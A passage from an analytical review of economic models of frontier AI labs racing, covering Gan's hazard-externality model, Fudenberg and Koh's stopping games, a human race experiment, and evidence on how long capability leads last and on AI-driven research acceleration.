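The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a disaster, and the second discounts for time. $B$ is what a lab is worth whether or not it leads the market, $\Pi$ is the prize for leading, and $p_n$ is the lab's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

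Let $M$ be the hazard that the industry avoids if every lab arrives a month later. If only one lab slows down, the industry avoids $M/N$. The lab gives up a fraction $r$ of its value by waiting, and a further $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ because its odds of winning get worse, where $\pi=\Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It therefore accepts the delay only if

$$M>Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

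A rule that sets the same research share for every lab does not change anyone's odds, and it avoids all of $M$. The labs' joint profit rises whenever $M>r$.

Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and assumes that the prize is half of the industry's value. With three labs, a lab acting alone waits another month only if $M$ is above 8.3 percent, while a rule common to all three requires only 0.25 percent. Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

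Suppose a month's delay by all three labs would avoid a 3 percent risk of disaster. A lab that waits alone avoids only 1 percent and gives up 2.75 percent, so it has reason not to wait. If all three waited, each would avoid 3 percent and give up 0.25 percent.

In Gan's main scenario, $M$ rises as labs do more research, so the labs speed up until $M$ reaches the level at which they would accept a delay. The table shows where that happens with three labs.

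| | Hazard a month's delay must avoid | Share of computing power on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 8.3 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
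| Common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Under the common rule, labs use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research, but their total computing power keeps growing. By month 69 it has doubled more than eleven times, so 0.06 percent of it is over three times what a racing lab used for research at the start. The 69-month timeline therefore depends on labs continuing to buy chips at the same pace while using almost none of them for capability research. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

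### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which eliminates 91 percent of that increase. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards eliminates only the remaining 39 percent of the increase. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest eliminates 65 percent of the increase.

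The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A month's head start improves a lab's prospects by 2.5 percent. If the lab counted all the danger it added, it would speed up by a month only when the added danger was below 2.75 percent (the 2.5 percent plus 0.25 percent for discounting). Because it counts only a third of the danger, it speeds up even when the added danger is up to three times that much. So neither 91 nor 39 percent is the true share of the blame, and a policy that removed either force would prevent most of the extra risk.

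Two racing labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and take 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. They would put in less than three labs would because each would bear half of the danger it adds instead of a third, and would have only one rival to take the prize from. Four labs would put in 95 percent, everything left after safety research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 81 percent. Unlike the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study, Gan's labs keep their own computing power when another lab joins.

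These figures assume that each lab's research becomes less dangerous as the number of labs grows, so that the industry's total hazard stays the same at any given research share. If each lab's research is instead equally dangerous however many labs there are, adding a fourth lab lowers the hazard that a month's delay must avoid from 8.3 to 8.0 percent. Each lab may then do less research, as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a disaster.

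### Restraint, audits and open publication

If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent, as under the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint, and find that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

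Safety rules that don't limit speed also lose some of their effect. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising internal controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. Gan considers a case in which audits lead every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety rather than 5 percent. Racing labs would put the rest into capability research, and the risk would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. If safety research instead became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old speed, but labs would respond by doing more capability research, which would raise it back to 66 percent.

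Open publication removes both the contest and the hazard externality. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all advance together and none can get ahead. With three labs, one lab's research brings everyone's arrival forward a third as much as the same effort by all three would, and it adds a third as much danger. Each lab therefore weighs benefit against danger in the same proportion as under the common rule, and average research falls to the same 0.06 percent.

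In the earlier models of free copying, this could leave a useful discovery unmade, but here the labs together gain from the delay. The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some of its research private has a reason to speed up that part. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use everything the labs published.

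### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that labs put half of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months, and then chooses the value of $\kappa$ that makes this an equilibrium. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any of that speed that is not explained by discounting and the hazard externality. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds.

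Labs might be fast for reasons other than competition. If their investors demanded a return of 33 percent a year instead of 3 percent, three labs would move at the same speed even without a contest, because $3r$ alone would be 8.3 percent a month. A common rule would also be faster, because it would use the same discount rate, and it would allow a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

They might also think the danger is smaller. The 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe are judgments, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, and the contest explains 69 or 20 percent of the gap, depending on the order. If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs go even faster than the model assumes, so the contest isn't needed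 to explain their speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they probably understate the risk in his scenario. But labs that believed them would go this fast even if they gained nothing by arriving first.

The length of the takeoff period also matters. If it is less than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose to put half their computing power into research. A shorter period packs the same 75 percent risk into fewer months, so hurrying spares a lab more danger, and a month's delay reduces the risk by less on balance. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals were at 50 percent would do better by either nearly stopping or going as fast as possible. Gan cites forecasts for this stretch of AI progress with medians from 9 to 18 months, so the model's main calibration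 fails for much of that range. If he keeps $\kappa$ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, labs in a nine-month takeoff race at 95 percent and finish in seven months.

Gan's benchmark is the labs' joint profit rather than total social value, but in the 75 percent scenario this probably does not change the verdict that the race is too fast. A catastrophe that kills everyone destroys the whole value of the future for people now alive, as it does for the labs, so the difference lies in how much each would lose by waiting a month. Even if life before advanced AI were worth nothing to people, a month's delay would reduce the future's value to them only by the share of people who die in that month. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, this loss is 0.2 percent, or just under 0.5 percent with a 3 percent yearly discount rate. At racing speed, the same delay would avoid a hazard of 8.3 percent.

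If the risk at full speed is only 5 percent, however, a month's delay at that speed avoids a 0.31 percent risk of disaster. The labs' joint profit would still rise slightly if they all slowed down, but a planner who discounts people's future lives at 3 percent might not want to slow the race at all.

Gan's labs also commit to one research share for the whole takeoff period. At full speed, the second half of the climb in capability takes only the last three months but carries three quarters of the hazard. A rule that let labs move quickly at first and slow down near the end might avoid much of the danger with a delay of less than 69 months. Gan's labs also cannot respond to what they see a rival do, unlike the firms in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh.

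## Whether rivals who can see each other will stop in time

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two such firms would go without a binding agreement.

In their model, each firm's technology rises by one level a year until the firm stops, after which it cannot restart. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, at a hazard rate that depends on the frontier, meaning the higher of the two levels. Once both have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

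Suppose a firm at level $x$ with a rival at level $y$ earns

$$\pi(x,y)=e^{0.10x-0.06y},$$

and the hazard is 0.01 times the frontier level, so 4 percent a year at level 4. If both firms advance together, each extra level raises each firm's profit by 10 percent and lowers it by 6, for a net gain of 4 percent. They should stop when the yearly danger has reached that gain, at level 4. But a firm deciding for itself counts the full 10 percent, because the 6 percent loss falls on its rival. It would go on until

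$$0.01x=0.10,$$

which is level 10. (The discount rate drops out, because a firm earns profits while it advances as well as after it stops.)

The chance of disaster on the way to level $x$ is $1-e^{-0.005x^2}$, which is 8 percent at level 4 and 39 percent at level 10. At a discount rate of 5 percent, stopping together at level 4 is worth 21.6 years of starting profit to each firm. Stopping together at level 10 is worth 19.2 years, less than the 20 years each would have if neither had begun.

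### Why they pass level 4 and stop at level 10

The next table shows a firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, if the two firms are level and each either stops now or carries on for six more years.

| | At level 4 | At level 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| The firm carries on and its rival stops | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Both carry on | 17.3 | 11.6 |
| The firm stops and its rival carries on | 10.6 | 7.3 |

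At level 4, a firm does better by continuing whether or not its rival stops, although both would rather stop together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. At level 12, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops and continue if its rival continues, so their interests no longer conflict and they only have to coordinate.

A 2025 report from RAND, an American policy research institute, models two states that each choose whether to accelerate. Their choices can combine in four ways, and the outcome depends on how each state ranks these combinations. The ranking can change as the technology becomes more dangerous. A ban that both states would break at level 4 might hold at level 12 if each could be confident the other was keeping it.

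Firms that can watch each other can be confident that if one stops at level 10, the other will too. The second firm would see its rival stop and would then be advancing alone, with a gain of 10 percent a level and a danger that now exceeds 10 percent a year, so it would also stop. Each firm can work this out beforehand, so neither risks being left behind by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past this point, and the argument extends to more than two firms. But watching each other doesn't help firms keep an agreement to stop at level 4, because a firm that saw its rival stop there would continue to level 10 alone.

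In this example, the stopping point is exactly 10 because a rival's progress does not change the percentage a firm gains from its own progress. In general, the result is a range of stopping points. The lower end is the level where a firm would stop if its rival had no technology. The upper end is the level where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would stay at the level both have reached. That assumption is wrong while both are racing, and it makes the firm overestimate what another level will earn.

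The two ends differ when firms compete for market share. Suppose each level raises a firm's profit by 5 percent through a better product and also wins it customers. For a firm tied with its rival, those customers add another 5 percent, so the upper end is again level 10. A firm at level 8 whose rival never started already has 69 percent of the market and fewer customers left to win, so it would stop at about level 8.1. In equilibrium, either both firms stop at level 10, or one stops first and the other stops later but before level 10.

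Level 4 maximizes the firms' joint profit, but a planner might choose another level. If a disaster would also end everything society gains from the technology, the planner stops when the hazard equals the percentage by which one more level raises that gain. If that percentage is 8, the race to level 10 goes too far, though by less than it does when measured against level 4. If it is 12, the firms stop too soon. The planner would stop at a lower level if a disaster would also destroy things the technology had not created.

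The results also depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard already reached continued forever, a firm would weigh its gain from another level against the increase in the hazard, not the hazard itself. In the example, a firm alone at level 0 would narrowly prefer never to start. At level 1 it would face a permanent danger of 1 percent a year, and would prefer continuing until disaster, worth 17.8 years of profit, to stopping there, worth 16.7. Fudenberg and Koh describe such a firm as having nothing left to lose. Adding the same amount of danger at every level would then prolong the race.

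### When news travels slowly

Firms may not see immediately that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a random delay before the news arrives. In an example with two firms that have already passed the point where they should stop, the hazard is now constant at 12 percent a year and profits are as before. Stopping together is worth 20 years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 7.7. If the news takes a year on average, stopping first is worth 17.1, less than stopping together, because the firm loses business and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out.

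Racing forever is therefore not an equilibrium, since either firm would gain by stopping. It becomes one only if the average delay exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}=\frac{0.12-0.10+0.06}{0.05\times0.10}=16\text{ years},$$

where $\alpha$ is the gain from a firm's own progress, $\beta$ is the loss from its rival's, $\lambda$ is the hazard and $r$ is the discount rate. Even then, the firms could also both stop.

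With shorter delays, each firm would rather stop second. Once its rival has stopped, a firm that keeps going until it hears the news can expect 19.6, compared with 17.1 for stopping first, so both may hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that they hold out only briefly when news is fast, because a shorter delay reduces the advantage of stopping second but not the danger of both racing on. By their formula, the average overshoot here is at most 0.9 levels if news takes a month and 0.2 if it takes a week.

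### When a rival might never stop

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is rational with probability $p$, and otherwise will never stop whatever happens. With an average delay of a year, stopping first is worth 17.1 against a rational rival that stops on hearing the news, but only 4.3 against one that never stops. The firm will go first only if

$$17.1p+4.3(1-p)\ge7.7,$$

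so $p$ must be at least 26 percent. Below that, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. Above it, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 13 percent when $p$ is one half, and below 0.2 percent when $p$ is 90 percent.

Those thresholds seem low. A lab that thought its rivals were more likely than not to be sensible would still stop first in this example. The high-trust result also applies only when both firms are rational. If one of them will never stop, the other cannot prevent the disaster by stopping.

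Faster news about a rival can make cooperation harder when trust is low. The firms might both plan to stop on a certain date, but a firm can cheat by racing on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped, and it loses little by doing so when news is quick. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, each firm thinks its rival is rational with a probability of only 8 percent. If news takes more than 2.3 periods on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, no equilibrium avoids the race. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove the only cooperation available, though only when distrust is extreme.

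### Keeping pace with safety

Real labs can restart after they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat to resume racing might support an early stop, such as at level 4, but might also sustain races past level 10. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related case in which two firms can develop at any speed up to a maximum and change speed whenever they like. Safety advances at a steady rate that the firms do not control. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both firms face a common hazard, and a pause ends it only when safety catches up.

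Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance exactly as fast as safety does, and a firm that is ahead may wait for the other to catch up. Each plan has to be in a firm's interest in every situation, including those the plan would never lead to.

Keep the same profits and discount rate, and let safety advance half a level a year. Pacing means that each firm's profit grows by 2 percent a year with no danger. Racing means growth of 4 percent a year, with a constant hazard while the frontier is above safety. Starting level with safety, the plans have these values in years of current profit:

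| Hazard above safety | Both race | Both pace | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 50 | 33 | Racing only |
| 3 percent a year | 25 | 33 | Racing and pacing |
| 6 percent a year | 14 | 33 | Pacing only |

The dividing lines are at 2 and 5 percent. With safety advancing at a fraction $g$ of full speed, they are

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-g)\alpha.$$

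The lower threshold is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard is below it, a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of a race by racing, so pacing cannot last. The upper threshold is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. A firm that is ahead of its rival and level with safety can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing down, even if the rival keeps racing. When the hazard is above 5 percent, slowing down is worth the lost growth, so the firm will not keep to a plan of racing in every situation.

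Between 2 and 5 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Two firms with the same technology and the same fears could end up either racing or pacing, and both would be better off pacing. Public commitments and visible restraint could do the most good in this range. At 1 percent, both firms prefer to race, so a chance to coordinate would not slow them down. Society might still want them to slow down if a disaster would hurt it more than it hurts them.

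Faster safety research favours pacing because firms would have less growth to give up. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the dividing lines would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, and only pacing, of the two plans, would survive at a hazard of 3 percent. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing remains an equilibrium for some low levels of danger, however close safety comes to full speed. Gan found that more productive safety research leads labs to speed up, but his model has no threshold that a lab can stay below.

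Starting too far ahead of safety can also rule out pacing. With a hazard of 3 percent, tied firms would pause and wait for safety only if they were less than 3.2 levels above it. Closing a gap of 3.2 levels already takes more than six years, during which profits stay flat and the danger continues. Firms further ahead than that would race even under the pacing plan.

Firms can also react to each other's past behaviour. Under one simple rule, each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper dividing line, this rule works if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. But this kind of cooperation serves profits, and any benefit to safety is incidental. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns developing at risky speeds than by pacing.

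### Models that nobody outside has seen

A lab may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals can't see the capability until it is deployed, which is also when it starts to produce profit and danger. During the lag, a firm can secretly go at full speed while its rival keeps pace with safety. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it never catches up. If safety advances at half of full speed, a two-year lag gives the cheating firm a lead of one level.

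In the example, pacing can survive only if the lag is shorter than a certain limit:

| Hazard above safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | None |
| 2.1 percent | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 percent | 5.6 years |
| 3 percent | 11.8 years |
| 5 percent or more | Any |

So a lag of several months matters here only when the hazard is just above 2 percent, where the firms are nearly indifferent between pacing and racing. But if all the yearly rates, including the discount rate, were ten times higher, all the lags would be ten times shorter, and the limit at a hazard of 30 percent would be 1.2 years. Frontier AI may well be closer to that case, since its capabilities and revenues have grown much faster than 10 percent a year.

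With any lag, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, however high the hazard. For this part of the model, Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium, which does not require firms to be willing to carry out their threats. They conclude that labs could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, follow the research from inside.

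### An experiment with people

These results assume that firms calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. Each then saw what the other had done. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

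Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers kept what they had earned along the way.

Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 61 units each when the maximum setback risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent and only 7 when it was 90 percent. Safe play was still fragile, because against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in a nine-round race would win the whole prize, with a setback risk of 10 percent even in the most dangerous version.

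Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would choose Safe more often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60. They found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the other groups behaved, and it differed from them by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of the paper's statistics indicate more Unsafe play in the 10 percent group, as one would expect, but one figure's caption gives the opposite direction.

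The clearest pattern came from unplanned analyses. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next, after allowing for the player's own last choice and position in the race. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) and not significant in another ($p=0.113$). When a player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimates were reversed, with players who were ahead taking more risks.

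In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people. Each model's play varied much less than people's. The researchers call their findings exploratory. When they tested a smaller model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. A model's choices in such a game may therefore reflect confusion or the wording of the instructions as much as any strategy.

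People in this game tended to match a rival's haste, even though the stakes were small and nobody had a career, a company or a country to defend. If people who run labs do the same, visible restraint could spread, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's models, and so could visible carelessness. The game cannot show how strong this tendency is in a lab, where boards, investors and regulators affect decisions and a mistake could cost billions of dollars.

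The experiment also does not test the main idea of those models, because a reckless winner lost only their own earnings, so nobody had a reason to stop in order to protect both players. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that rivalry caused the Unsafe choices. Tiokhin and Derex's earlier experiment, which assigned competitors at random, is better evidence that rivalry makes people hasty. A closer test of the theory would let one player's risks destroy both players' earnings and vary how quickly each player could see the other stop.

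## Whether arriving first in frontier AI wins a lasting prize

In the race game, whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. Frontier labs, the companies developing the most capable general AI models, compete without a known endpoint or a fixed prize. Most models of research races nevertheless assume a single finish line. Whitmeyer's theorem that racing firms discover too early by the symmetric planner's standard also assumes that the winner takes the whole prize. If being first in AI gives a lab only a few weeks' advantage, these race models overstate its incentive to hurry.

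### How long a lead has lasted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

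This counts models rather than labs, so it includes the times when one OpenAI model overtook another. By Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI led from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google DeepMind led. But other labs were never far behind. The table, calculated from Epoch's data, shows how long another lab took to release a model that scored at least as high as each leader.

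| Leading model | Release date | First model from another lab to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
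| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the next leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, after 47 days. Each score's uncertainty range is more than 10 points wide, so some of these changes in the lead may be noise. The scores are also weak evidence about models that a lab is using only internally, where it could have a longer lead.

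Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow a little later. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

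Followers can catch up partly because training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power this takes to a third, or even a tenth, each year. At the slower rate, a model that costs 300 million dollars to train today would cost 100 million in a year, even if chips did not get cheaper. A follower can also train its model on answers from a leader's model, which is called distillation. Once several labs offer equally good models, competition between them pushes prices down.

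The leader's success has not stopped its rivals from growing either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic an outlier. This growth shows that a lab can be second and still have a valuable business. One lab could still eventually take most of the market, since a leader's share can rise while everyone's sales are growing.

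### What a short lead is worth

The earlier rule, $\gamma>1-e^{-r\Delta}$, assumed that the winner keeps its share $\gamma$ of the benefits forever. Suppose instead that it keeps them only for a time $L$, after which competition removes the profit. The motive to win is then too strong, compared with the gain in total social value, only if

$$\gamma\,(1-e^{-rL})>1-e^{-r\Delta}.$$

When both periods are short, this condition is roughly $\gamma L>\Delta$. A lab that keeps a tenth of the benefits has too strong a motive only if its advantage lasts more than about ten times as long as the time by which it brings the discovery forward.

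If hurrying brings the discovery forward by a month and the discount rate is 5 percent, a permanent advantage makes the lab's motive to hurry 24 times as strong as it should be. With a seven-week advantage, the motive is only a sixth as strong as it should be, and the lab gains too little from hurrying, just as it would with no rival.

A smaller prize also weakens the contest in Gan's model. If the prize is worth half the industry's value, one of three labs will wait a month alone only if the delay avoids a hazard of at least 8.3 percent. That threshold falls to about 2.3 percent if the prize is worth a tenth of the industry's value, which is still well above the 0.25 percent threshold under a common rule.

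As in the earlier examples, a race can even be slower than is best for society if the loser gets a large enough share of the prize. Two labs that reach the same capabilities two months apart and both find plenty of customers may be closer to that case than to a patent race.

One objection is that the billions of dollars a lab spends buy more than a single seven-week lead. The data centres it builds, the researchers it hires and the methods it develops may help with every later model. If that investment puts the whole programme a few weeks ahead of where it would have been, the lab may win many short leads in a row. Together these can be worth a lot, though a rival can catch up at any later step.

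### When AI speeds up AI research

The main argument for a lasting prize is that AI can do AI research. A lab with a better model could use it to develop the next one sooner, and repeat this until a small lead became impossible to close. If this is right, that point is still ahead, and the short leads of the past few years would be weak evidence of the value of reaching it first.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

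$$\rho\times u\times c>1.$$

Here $\rho$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The number $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and $c$ is the number of points the index rises for a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They set $\rho$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, and estimate $c$ at 6.5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those 4.5 points must in turn at least double research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

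To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude model in the comparison, Opus 4.8, is 16 points above the one available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by 48 percent instead of 100. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only 4 percent.

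This calculation is sensitive to the assumed growth rates, however. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold each year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, $\rho$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. No lab has published how it divides its research budget between staff, experiments and AI, so outsiders cannot tell which growth rates are right.

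The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Both results come from companies that sell these models.

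Acceleration could still stall. Suppose the cost of training is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Labs may also run short of good data or of computing power for experiments, or AI may make the easy improvements quickly and then slow down. Some new methods may work well only in larger training runs, so labs would need more chips to benefit from them.

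In a METR (2026) research note, two of the paper's nine authors say they do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether a small lead would grow

Even if AI progress keeps accelerating on its own, a lead won't necessarily last longer. Suppose two labs have the same staff, chips and research methods, but one is three months ahead. If neither learns from the other, the follower reaches each level of capability three months after the leader, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

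When progress speeds up, a three-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score rose by about 1.3 points a month, so a three-month lead was worth about 4 points. If progress became five times as fast, the same lead would be worth 20 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could leave labs with slightly different technical skills holding very different amounts of power.

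The prize therefore depends on what a lab can do with those three months. The lead becomes longer as well as larger if the lab can win customers who never leave or obtain chips that its rival would have used, but the prize is still temporary if the lab can only sell a better model until its rival catches up.

Learning from rivals has the opposite effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when organisations share improvements, the field can accelerate itself even if no lab could do so alone. In an invented example with three labs, each improvement leads to 0.5 times as much further improvement at the same lab and 0.3 times as much at each of the others.

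Suppose one of three labs makes 10 units of improvement. In the next round it makes 5 more and the other two make 3 each, for a total of 11. In the round after that, the first lab makes 4.3 and the others make 3.9 each, for a total of 12.1. Total progress gets faster each round, but the first lab's lead over each of the others levels off at about 12.5 units. A lab working alone would add 5 units, then 2.5, and so on, so its progress would fade.

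So AI that improves itself does not by itself ensure that one lab wins the prize. If improvements spread quickly, a lab that speeds up its own research also speeds up its rivals' research. As in the earlier models of copying, the lab may then do less research than is best for society, unless the harms of faster progress outweigh the benefits.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, studies how a lead could grow through the economy. His model has two competing economies rather than two companies. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. At the same time, the follower copies and catches up. When there is enough hardware for everyone and investment adjusts quickly, the gap can grow even if AI does not improve itself, as long as

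$$\beta\rho_d>ab.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly a gap in use adds to the gap in technology, $\rho_d$ is how strongly a gap in technology adds to the gap in use, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise shrink. If both would shrink by 20 percent a year, $ab$ is 0.04, and the lead grows if $\beta$ and $\rho_d$ are each above 0.2. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also widen its lead by using its higher income to buy more hardware.

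Sytsma ran thousands of simulations of two economies, with randomly chosen parameters. The economies moved back towards equality in about 20 percent of the simulations, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the eventual gap larger. With fast investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the other economy within 20 years in 46 percent of simulations with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one. In 96 percent of the simulations with a gap that large, better AI directly sped up further AI progress.

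These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself uniformly from −30 to +50 percent a year. This means he assumed that the gap grows by itself in five draws out of eight, and in his model the leader always pulls away when it does. Even at the fastest rate of catching up he allows, halving a technology gap takes more than two years. AI labs have been matching one another's best models within about two months, though the leader has usually advanced by then.

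Labs also differ from economies in ways that make it easier to catch up. Employees can change companies, and customers can switch to another lab's model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, so a follower can keep up with a richer leader as long as its investors remain confident. If they lose confidence, the follower might quit, as in the earlier theoretical models where a small lead ends the race.

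### Why believing in the prize is enough

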